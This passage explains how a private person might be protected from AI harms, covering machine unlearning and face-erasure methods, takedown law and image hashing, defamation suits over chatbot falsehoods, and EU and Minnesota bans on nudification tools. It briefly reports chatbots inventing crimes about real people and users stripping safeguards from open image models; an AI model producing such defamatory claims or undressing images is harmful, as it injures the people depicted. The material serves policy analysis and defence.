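Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with its original version. It minimises

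(2/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

over the text to forget, where *p*₀ is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. The effect is to multiply each step of gradient ascent by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), with *r* = *p*/*p*₀. At the start *r* is 1 and the step has its full size. As the model forgets, *r* falls towards zero and so does the step. For the one-weight model with β = 1, the two methods compare as follows.

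| Steps | Gradient ascent: θ | Gradient ascent: probability of "Mill Road" | NPO: θ | NPO: probability of "Mill Road" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −3.7 | 2.5% | −2.3 | 9.0% |
| 10 | −8.6 | 0.02% | −3.3 | 3.5% |
| 100 | −98.6 | practically 0 | −5.9 | 0.3% |

NPO forgets more slowly, but it keeps the weight within a reasonable range. Neither method has a natural stopping point. Ideally, each would stop at the probability a retrained model would give, but nobody knows that probability without retraining.

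The other common safeguard is to train on ordinary text at the same time. Gradient difference minimises the loss on R minus the loss on F, so each step is

θ ← θ − η(**g**_R − **g**_F)

Mandal and Gottwald note that the two parts are hard to balance when one set is much larger than the other, and the nurse's few sentences would face the rest of the web. Gradient surgery removes from the forgetting step whatever would damage the rest:

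**g**_F − ((**g**_R · **g**_F)/(**g**_R · **g**_R)) **g**_R

Suppose a model has two weights, and **g**_F is (2, 1) while **g**_R is (1, 0). Plain ascent would move both weights, and moving the first would worsen the model's other answers. Surgery changes **g**_F to (0, 1), so only the second weight moves. This reduces the damage to the other answers, though Mandal and Gottwald find it still needs careful tuning.

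Zhang and colleagues tested their method, NPO, on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. The model is trained on all 200, and the unlearning method must then remove some without affecting the others. Earlier methods struggled to remove 10 percent of the authors. NPO, combined with training on the remaining text, gave reasonable results when removing 50 percent. Invented authors are a fair stand-in for private people, since the model learns about them from a small amount of text. But the testers had all the text they wanted the model to unlearn, which may not be true for a real person.

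None of this helps much with the conviction. If training lowers the probability of "stealing medicines", the model can still say that the nurse committed fraud. Zhang and colleagues describe a more suitable variant, which trains the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", to questions about the person. This is probably the closest method to what noyb wants for Holmen. It would work for a private person because the model does not need to have stored anything about them. The training does need examples that teach the model to distinguish this Anna Larsen from the others, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is useless.

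A further method works on the model's internal state. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, **h**, and passes it to the next. Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces a meaningless **h** in a middle layer, while other text produces the same **h** as before:

loss = ‖**h**(F) − *c***u**‖² + α‖**h**(R) − **h**₀(R)‖²

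Here **u** is a random direction chosen once, *c* sets how far to push, **h**₀ is the state of the original model, and α sets the balance between the two aims. The later layers cannot turn the scrambled state into an answer. Li and colleagues designed the method for dangerous technical knowledge, which appears in many documents, and one person's address provides much less text to train on.

### Erasing a name from an image generator

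For image generators, Gandikota and colleagues found a way to erase a concept that needs only its name. Stable Diffusion can predict the noise in a picture with the user's words and without them, and the difference shows which way the words pull the picture. The method trains a copy of the model to be pulled the opposite way:

new prediction with the name ← old prediction without it − η × (old prediction with the name − old prediction without it)

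Suppose the old model predicts 0.30 for one point in the picture without the name and 0.50 with it. With η = 1, the copy learns to predict 0.10 when the name appears. Training takes 1,000 steps, and the old model supplies all the examples. In tests, the method removed the styles of five modern artists, nudity, and whole classes of objects.

What gets erased depends on which weights the developer trains. Adjusting only those that connect the prompt to the picture erases Van Gogh's style when a user types his name and has little effect on other painters' styles. Adjusting the others removes his style whatever the prompt, along with parts of other artists' styles. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes related methods that map a name to something more general, such as "Van Gogh" to "Artist". Gandikota and colleagues claimed that even users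 with access to the weights could not get around the erasure. According to *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), most researchers working on such methods have since paid little attention to whether the erasure survives further fine-tuning.

The method could work well for a film star but not for the nurse, because the model has not connected her name with her face. The difference between the two predictions would reflect only what the model associates with "Anna" and "Larsen" in general, perhaps a Scandinavian-looking woman. Training the model away from that would make pictures of other people worse without protecting the nurse, since the colleague in case B uploads her photo and need not type her name.

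### Replacing one face with another

Two methods, GUIDE and SUGAR, start from a photo, which suits a private person much better. They change EG3D, a program that generates faces. An encoder converts the photo into a list of numbers, called a code, and a generator turns the code back into a picture. Normally the picture shows the person in the photo. After unlearning, the same code should produce a picture of somebody else.

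According to *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier method, GUIDE, chooses the replacement by moving from the person's code towards the average face. It then trains the generator to give matching results for the two codes by minimising a weighted sum of the differences in the generator's internal features, the general look of the pictures, and the identity that face-recognition software finds in them.

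Replacing a forgotten person's face with an average one has two drawbacks. As more people are forgotten, the faces the model produces for everyone else start to drift towards the average too. And forgotten people all come out looking much the same, so anyone who sees that face can tell that the person asked to be removed.

SUGAR trains a second network, T, to pick a different replacement for each person. If **w** is the person's code and **m** the average code, the replacement is

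**w**′ = **m** − *d* × T(**w** − **m**)/‖T(**w** − **m**)‖

where *d* sets the distance from the average. With **m** = (1, 1), **w** = (4, 5) and *d* = 10, and if T left the direction unchanged, the replacement would be (1, 1) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−5, −7), on the far side of the average face. In practice T learns a direction that keeps the person's general features and changes who they appear to be. SUGAR gives the same treatment to codes close to the person's own, so that other photos of them lead to a stranger as well. To protect everyone else, it penalises changes to the weights that matter most for similar faces:

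penalty = ½ Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is a weight's old value and F_i measures how much the neighbouring faces depend on it.

To measure the damage to people who had not asked to be removed, Nguyen and colleagues compared pictures of them from before and after the removal. These scores are for faces from the generator's training data, and a score of 1 would mean that the software detected no change in identity.

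| People forgotten | GUIDE | SUGAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

SUGAR is clearly better, but the reported improvement of up to 700 percent comes mostly from the last row, where GUIDE's score was so close to zero that even a low score would be many times larger. SUGAR's score also falls with every addition to the list. After 50 removals, the forgotten people still scored 0.24 against their old pictures, not far below the 0.36 for people who were supposed to stay the same.

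The results with human judges are more encouraging. Sixty participants tried to pick the picture of a given person out of five generated pictures. They recognised retained people 86 percent of the time with SUGAR and 1.9 percent with GUIDE. For forgotten people, 80 to 100 percent of participants failed, depending on the face. Random guessing would fail 80 percent of the time, so the forgotten people seem to have become unrecognisable.

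The generator can be made to forget a face it never trained on, because the encoder can find an address for any photo. Some of the forgotten people came from a collection outside the training data. *LEGATO* (2026), a later method, also works from a single picture and is tested on other pictures of the same person. The nurse could therefore send in one photo and be forgotten by a model that had never trained on pictures of her. But EG3D makes only faces, and the hosted editor in case B probably processes uploaded photos differently. Nguyen and colleagues report removing up to 200 people, while a popular service might receive that many requests in a day.

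### When the developer cannot find the person's data

Gradient ascent and its successors need the text that the model should forget, which a developer often cannot supply. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a person who asked OpenAI in 2023 for a copy of all their personal data in its training material and then complained to the Dutch authority. OpenAI said that it does not index its training data by person. It said it can search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find everything that mentions the person. It did not find this person's email address. It promised to filter their verified details out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The commission closed the case after the complainant did not reply to its last letter.

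The nurse's result would probably be similar. The forum post does not contain her email address, so a search for it would miss the post. She could send the developer the post if she knew it existed. She could also send the chatbot's answer for the developer to use as the text to forget, though the model may still be able to state the street in wordings she has not seen.

In October 2026 Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026), proposed a method for developers who cannot go back to a person's original pictures. It requires preparation:

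1. After training, the developer runs all of each person's photos through the model and averages the resulting lists of numbers into one prototype per person.
2. It stores the prototypes in a separate memory, which the model consults when it makes a prediction.
3. When somebody asks to be forgotten, the developer deletes their prototype.
4. It then briefly trains the model again on one new photo of that person and on other people's data. This training discourages the model from making confident predictions about the person without the memory.

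Handling a request was up to 54.8 times faster than retraining, not counting the time needed to build the memory. After 50 people were removed from a collection of celebrity photos, an attack designed to detect whether someone had been in the training data did little better than chance.

Another of their tests is less reassuring. They trained a model to estimate people's age groups from family photos and had it forget five people. The attack again did little better than chance, but the model's score on those people's photos fell only from 86 to 82 out of 100. A model retrained without them scored 51. Unlearning aims to match the retrained model, so by that standard the first model had forgotten very little. All the tests used software that classifies faces, and the method has not been shown to stop a generator from drawing a face.

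Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also prepare for removal requests in advance, but without a memory of individuals. The developer first trains a model on an anonymised copy of its data, then fine-tunes it on the originals. For each request, the developer returns to the first model and repeats the fine-tuning without that person's records. The model can then reveal only what it learned about them from the anonymised copy. One version of the method limits the chance of linking a record in that copy to its owner to 1 in *k*, where the developer chooses *k*. The four data sets they used were tables and images, far smaller than the text used to train a chatbot, and repeating the fine-tuning on most of the web for each request could take a lot of computation.

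Fan and colleagues' method requires more personal information about the people it is meant to protect, because a developer must know which pictures show the same person to build the memory. For photos from the open web, that means running face recognition on everyone in them, including people who never make a request. Fan and colleagues treat the prototypes as privacy-sensitive but did not test whether someone could reconstruct a face from one.

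## The view that published copies should be taken down

Blocking and unlearning both depend on whoever runs the model. Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and take down the picture after somebody posts it. A social network can delete a picture from case B or case C without knowing which program made it.

The nurse therefore asks only that the company hosting the picture take it down. She doesn't have to find out who made it or argue about whether a model's weights contain her face. She doesn't even have to prove that the picture is fake, since a real intimate photo posted without her consent should come down too.

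Much of the harm also comes from circulation. A fake picture of a woman is an intrusion even if it stays on a stranger's disk, but she can't lose a job over it until somebody shares it. Taking copies down doesn't prevent the picture from being made but is meant to keep its audience small, so speed matters a great deal.

### The Take It Down Act

The main American law of this kind is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It makes posting intimate images without consent a federal crime and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The criminal part took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare.

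The crime covers real intimate images and what the Act calls digital forgeries. A forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published the forgery online without the victim's consent, and that publication caused, or was intended to cause, psychological, financial or reputational harm. The crime does not cover matters of public concern, or anything the victim had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

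The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate, extort or distress someone is also a crime, with a maximum of 18 months if the victim is an adult. The stranger in case C could therefore commit a crime without posting anything.

The Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, notes that sending an image to one other person may not count, although a federal court once treated Twitter direct messages as publishing under another section of the same communications law. The colleague's picture went round the hospital's group chats, which fall between a private message and a public post. A court that finds the word ambiguous may have to interpret it in the colleague's favour.

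The removal duty does not depend on any prosecution. It applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' own material, such as messages, videos, images or games, and to any site that regularly hosts non-consensual intimate images. Internet access providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish content they have chosen themselves, probably including a newspaper site with a comment section.

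For the nurse, the procedure would go like this:

1. She sends the platform a written request with her signature, her contact details and enough information to locate the picture. She adds a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, along with anything that helps the platform to check this. Somebody she has authorised can do all of this for her.
2. The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request.
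3. Within the same 48 hours, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies.
4. If the platform does nothing, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency.

This is much less than OpenAI requires for a removal from ChatGPT's answers. The Act does not require a passport, a link to somebody else's chat or evidence of harm.

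The FTC began enforcing the duty on May 19, 2026. Breaking it counts as an unfair or deceptive business practice, with a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The FTC advises platforms to give every request a reference number so victims can track it. In the week before the deadline, its chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Discord and Snapchat, according to an FTC press release (2026). On May 20, Newsroom America, a news aggregator, listed further warning letters to a dozen websites. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC tells victims to file a complaint once 48 hours have passed. The Act does not let them sue the platform themselves.

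Two legal questions could weaken all this. The first is whether platforms have to remove fakes at all. The criminal part of the Act treats "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could conclude that the two terms mean different things and that Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty. A court could also find that forgeries are included, because the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The second reading seems stronger, and the FTC has adopted it.

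The other question is how the Take It Down Act fits with Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from most civil liability for what their users post. The Act doesn't address this. A platform facing a penalty could claim immunity under Section 230, and the FTC would have to argue that the newer law overrides it.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act covers only depictions of uncovered intimate parts or sexual acts, a definition borrowed from a 2022 federal law. If the image editor in case B replaced the nurse's uniform with underwear, she would probably have no claim under the Act, however humiliating the picture. It also doesn't cover a realistic video of her stealing medicines, or a clone of her voice confessing to it.

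The Act doesn't cover text either, so it does nothing about the false conviction in case A. It also doesn't apply to the pictures in case C while they stay on the stranger's computer, because no platform has a copy to remove. The add-on model is harder to classify. If the stranger uploads it to a site where people share such files, the site is hosting a set of numbers, which is not a visual depiction of anybody. The Act would, however, cover nude sample pictures posted beside the file.

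Copies in private chats are hard to take down in practice. The FTC counts messaging apps among the covered platforms, but with end-to-end encryption the company cannot see what its users send. If a colleague shows the nurse the picture on a phone, she knows it exists but may not be able to tell the company where to find it.

### Finding the other copies

A takedown request covers only the copies the nurse has found. To find others, platforms use image hashes, short codes computed from images, which are much quicker to compare than the images themselves.

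An exact hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it can find identical files but not a copy with a trimmed edge. A perceptual hash is computed from the broad pattern of light and dark, which survives small changes. A simple version shrinks the picture to a few squares, measures the brightness of each, and writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for the others.

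Suppose the software shrinks the fake picture of the nurse to nine squares, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The table compares this picture with a slightly cropped copy and an unrelated photo. The exact hash in the table is a toy rule that treats the nine numbers as the whole file. It multiplies each number by its position in the row, adds up the results and keeps the last three digits.

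| Picture | Brightness of the nine squares | Average | Exact hash | Perceptual hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 200, 125, 60, 180, 90, 50, 170, 80, 40 | 110.6 | 290 | 110100100 |
| Cropped copy | 195, 100, 55, 175, 85, 50, 165, 75, 45 | 105.0 | 145 | 100100100 |
| Unrelated photo | 60, 150, 180, 140, 70, 160, 50, 80, 90 | 108.9 | 570 | 011101000 |

The exact hashes have nothing in common, so a platform searching for 290 would miss the cropped copy. The perceptual hashes of the original and the copy differ in one digit out of nine, while those of the original and the unrelated photo differ in four. A platform that allows a one-digit difference would catch the copy but not the unrelated photo.

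Real systems use longer codes. PDQ, a perceptual hash published by Meta, produces codes of 256 binary digits, and two images usually count as a match if their codes differ in 31 or fewer. Two random codes would differ in about 128 digits, with a standard deviation of 8, so an accidental match would be extremely rare. Real photos are less random than that, and false matches do happen. Heavy cropping defeats PDQ, and so does cutting out the nurse's face and pasting it into a new scene.

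Adults can use StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL launched in 2021, to seek the removal of intimate images of themselves if they have a copy of the picture.

1. The nurse answers a few questions on the website and selects the picture on her phone or computer.
2. Software in her browser computes the hash on her own device. The picture stays there, so she does not have to send a nude image of herself to strangers in order to have it removed.
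3. StopNCII adds the hash to a shared list and gives her a case number and a PIN, with which she can check on the case or withdraw it.
4. Participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, compare the list with pictures on their services.
5. When one matches, the company checks it against its own rules and decides whether to remove it.

The nurse needs to do this only once for all participating companies, and StopNCII can stop a picture from appearing on a service where nobody has posted it yet. The Take It Down Act offers neither advantage, but companies join StopNCII voluntarily. The Act's duty to look for other copies covers only "known identical copies", which on a literal reading excludes the cropped one, so a platform that uses perceptual hashes may be doing more than the law requires.

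A hash list does not help against new pictures. The stranger in case C can generate another image of the nurse in seconds, with a different pose and background, and its hash will match nothing on the list. The nurse would have to see each new picture before she could report it.

### Broader rights over a likeness

Lawmakers in the United States and Denmark have proposed rights over a person's likeness that would apply with or without nudity. Neither proposal is in force.

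The American bill is the NO FAKES Act. McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, describes it as a federal intellectual-property right in a person's own voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes unless the person shown had licensed them (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). An underwear picture of the nurse or a fake recording of her voice could qualify. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor what users post as well as respond to requests.

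The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on September 30 Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked an attempt by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to pass it. One objection is enough when a sponsor asks the Senate to approve a bill without a recorded vote. The bill could still come to an ordinary vote, but that would take up scarce Senate floor time.

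Denmark began earlier and has also been delayed. In June 2025 the government and six other parties agreed to amend the copyright act. According to the Danish Ministry of Culture, one of the two new protections would protect the general population from the sharing of realistic, digitally generated imitations of their personal characteristics, such as appearance and voice. The draft extended this protection to foreign nationals. The law was due to take effect in July 2026 but had not been passed by then. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) records that the Commission sent comments on the draft in February. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in October, and B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the new year.

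The Danish bill would not need its own takedown procedure, because the EU already has one. Under the Digital Services Act, anybody can notify a platform of illegal content, but the notice has to explain why the content is illegal, which depends on other EU and national laws. At present, a Danish nurse reporting a fake that is neither sexual nor defamatory might struggle to name the law it breaks. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the draft would provide the legal basis for using the procedure against unauthorised imitations.

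The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline like the 48 hours in the American law. The Danish bill also concerns sharing, so it would leave the stranger in case C free to make pictures at home. It exempts satire, parody and political or social criticism, though Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the exemptions would not protect misinformation that poses serious dangers to others.

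### Suing over false text

The traditional remedy for the invented conviction in case A is a defamation suit. In the United States, the nurse would generally have to show that the chatbot's operator made a false statement of fact about her to someone else, that the operator was at least negligent, and that she suffered harm. Public figures have to meet a higher standard than negligence, proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

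*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American case to reach judgment. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT warned of errors and Riehl soon established that the story was untrue. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it had the higher degree of fault the court required because he was a well-known broadcaster, and that he had suffered no damage because Riehl never published the claim.

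The nurse would have a better case than Walters on some of these points. She is not a public figure, the landlord may well have believed the answer, and if he refused her a flat because of it, she can show a loss. Proving negligence would still be difficult. The court did not accept that OpenAI was careless simply because it released a product it knew could make mistakes, and it gave weight to the company's warnings and efforts to reduce errors. A company is in a weaker position if it lets the statement appear again after a specific complaint, so she should report the answer even if she intends to sue.

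Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He alleged that the falsehoods continued after he complained. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias. He sued Google that October over other false statements. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google in 2025 because a search summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result.

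Jeffery Battle's case against Microsoft is closest to the problem of the other Anna Larsens. Bing's AI-generated answer mixed up Battle, a veteran and businessman, with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of plotting against the United States. In 2024 a court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the court did not rule on who is responsible for such mistakes.

Section 230 may protect AI companies less than it protects social networks. The law covers material from someone else, and a service loses the protection if it helped create the material. A chatbot's answer is at least partly the company's own product, though courts have not settled this.

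European courts may be quicker to help. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely stated that Campact, a campaign organisation, was funded by taxpayers. An order not to repeat the conviction may help the nurse more than damages would, but she would need a lawyer to get one, and the company might have to block her name to comply.

### The objection from free speech

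The main objection to takedown duties is that they lead platforms to remove lawful material. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics argue that people can request the removal of legal images and that those who posted them cannot challenge a platform's decision. American copyright law lets uploaders contest a takedown and makes the sender of a knowingly false notice liable for damages, but the Take It Down Act does neither.

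The incentives also favour removal. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 1 percent chance of being valid. If the FTC penalised every failure in full, leaving the picture up would cost the platform an average of 0.01 × $53,088, or about $531. Removing it costs almost nothing, because the Act shields platforms that remove images in good faith. The real risk is far smaller, since the FTC won't pursue every failure, but a platform with thousands of requests and 48 hours to deal with them will still be tempted to remove pictures without checking closely. This could harm adult performers whose rivals or former partners file false requests, and news sites whose readers share a picture of public interest. Some people also expect the powerful to abuse the law, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use it himself.

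Supporters can reply that the category is narrow. A reviewer can usually see at once whether a picture shows nudity, and taking a lawful one offline for a few days seldom does serious damage, while a fake can reach everybody in the hospital within an hour. The request also needs a signature and contact details, which discourages casual abuse. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, mostly under the strictest constitutional test. Those decisions support the criminal part of the Act, but they do not settle whether the removal duty is constitutional.

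The lack of an appeal seems to be the strongest part of the objection and the easiest to fix. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give uploaders a reason for a removal and, with exceptions for small firms, a way to complain. Congress could add the same right without extending the 48-hour deadline, because the picture could stay down while the platform considers the appeal.

The NO FAKES Act and the Danish bill can't be defended by pointing to the narrowness of the category, because they would create a broader right. A moderator deciding whether a fake video of a hospital manager is parody needs to understand the joke, and probably the dispute behind it. The broader right would protect the nurse from many more pictures, but the manager could also use it to have the staff's satire removed.

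## The view that the tools should be banned

An objection form, an erasure request and a takedown notice all require the nurse to act, and they leave the tools legal. Supporters of a ban would make software that undresses people in photos illegal unless the person shown had agreed, so the rule would protect her before the colleague opened the app, even if she had never heard of it.

Supporters of a ban also argue that the usual remedies come too late. In FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*, Molly Kelley, one of a group of women in Minnesota who campaign against such software, says the harm lies in creating the picture, which laws against sharing do not cover. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, calls removal after the harm "not nearly enough".

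An audit from autumn 2026 suggests how much searching victims have to do under the present system. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) looked up all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for fake pornography, leaked pictures and similar material. They linked 50 members to such sites, 46 of them women, though only eight had a fake picture online at the time. For 22 members, a site showed the person's biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing app (also called a nudification tool). A takedown notice for a fake picture doesn't help against such a page, because the picture may not exist yet. The nurse is much less likely than a politician to appear on these sites, but if she did, she would have no one to search them all for her.

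### The European Union's ban

The European Union now has a rule of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the list of banned practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Both have applied since December 2, 2026.

Under the first prohibition, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, nobody may put on the market, supply or use an AI system that makes or alters realistic pictures, video or sound depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material, and applies regardless of consent.

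The definition of consent requires the person depicted to agree personally to the particular picture. The nurse's silence doesn't count as consent, and neither does her permission for a staff photo or for an earlier nude picture. Under the regulation, a company that offers a system intended for making nudes of real people should have a reliable way to collect the depicted person's consent and prove it later. A checkbox where the uploader vouches for somebody else, like the one Sora used for family photos, would probably not be enough.

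The ban is narrow in other ways. The table applies the regulation's explanations to requests that somebody might make about the nurse.

| Request | Does the ban cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A realistic nude version of her staff photo | Yes |
| The same photo with underwear instead of the uniform | No, if no intimate parts show |
| A real topless photo of her, altered to show her fully naked | Yes, because it exposes more |
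| A real nude photo of her with a new background | No |
| A fake recording of her voice during sex | Yes |
| A nude cartoon of her | No |
| A realistic video of her stealing medicines | No |

A generated picture or recording counts as realistic if it believably reproduces her face, voice or body, even if the body looks nothing like hers or the setting is absurd.

### Safeguards and open models

The ban applies to a company that intends its software to make such pictures without consent, even if the software has filters. It applies to a company offering a general image generator or chatbot only if the forbidden output is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

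The regulation lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable tricks. The company must also respond when somebody reports that a trick has worked. For the image editor in case B, refusing to undress people was a company policy and is now a condition of doing business in the EU. The regulation does not specify how low the failure rate of such refusals must be.

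A ban is harder to apply to open-weight models, because developers have no control over copies that people have already downloaded. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, warns that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it (Köver 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

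The regulation partly addresses this objection. According to Köver, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has made a new system and is liable for it. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish site that campaigns for internet freedom, Alexandersson (2026) applies this to add-on models, writing that someone who makes one for undressing people counts as a provider and has a provider's duties. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not protect them because it does not cover forbidden practices. Alexandersson finds it less clear whether publishing weights alone can break the ban.

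The dispute may depend on how much work it takes to remove a safeguard. A developer has to expect users to get around its protections when they can do so "without significant technical modification". If disabling a filter like the one in the first Stable Diffusion counts as a significant modification, the developer can publish a model with a minimal filter and leave the blame to its users. If it doesn't, the developer has to build the protection into the weights, where lasting protection is much harder to achieve. A middle reading seems most likely, since the regulation requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, with open-source release as an example. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, so developers can still press the Commission for a clear answer.

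The stranger in case C is also hard to classify. Their add-on lets a model draw the nurse's face, but the ability to draw naked bodies may come from the original model or another add-on. Anyone who published the face add-on could say it was meant for portraits.

### Complaints, courts and fines

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as xAI does with Grok, and systems embedded in the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, including the typical small nudification app. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver.

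People and organisations can complain to these authorities or go directly to court. The AI Office has an online complaint form for the systems it supervises. A complaint about a tool has to identify it, which the nurse may be unable to do if all she has is a picture from a group chat. But because organisations can complain, a women's group could report an app before anybody had used it on her. If she wants compensation, she will probably have to rely on national law, and the regulation leaves existing national rights to one's image, privacy and dignity intact.

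The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €700 million, while a nudification business that takes in €2 million a year would owe at most €140,000, which it might regard as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the product could hurt that business more, if the authority can find the operator.

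### Minnesota's law and xAI's lawsuit

The US state of Minnesota passed its own ban a few months before the EU's took effect. The House approved it 132–1 and the Senate 65–0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026. The law forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part not visible in the original photo, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The nurse would therefore have a clearer route to compensation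 than under the EU regulation.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US constitution. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August. On September 4 the district judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law. The ruling turned mainly on timing: xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, which suggested that it did not fear serious harm. On October 2 the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, suspended the law during xAI's appeal in a one-sentence order without reasons. The appeal was still under review in early November. Neither order shows how the courts will decide the constitutional question, and for now the nurse could not rely on the law.

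In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argues that the law is hopelessly broad, despite having no sympathy for nudification apps or Grok. Masnick compares it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 under strict scrutiny, the test that a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The earlier law passed because it required intentional sharing without the person's consent and had seven exemptions, including for journalism, medicine and science. The definition of the new offence that MPR News gives mentions neither consent nor intent. Taken literally, it would stop a woman from asking an image generator for a nude portrait of herself.

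xAI proposed that the state use the narrower definitions in its existing deepfake law and in the federal Take It Down Act, and add exceptions for such things as parody. Kelley and other women objected that those laws deal only with sharing. This does not quite answer xAI, since lawmakers could borrow the definition of a forbidden picture and still punish its creation. Minnesota has a better reply. According to a brief from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, xAI has challenged the whole law before anybody enforced it, so it must show that the unconstitutional uses of the law outweigh the constitutional ones. Most nudified pictures are probably made without the subject's agreement, and a court could deal with the woman who wants her own portrait when such a case arises.

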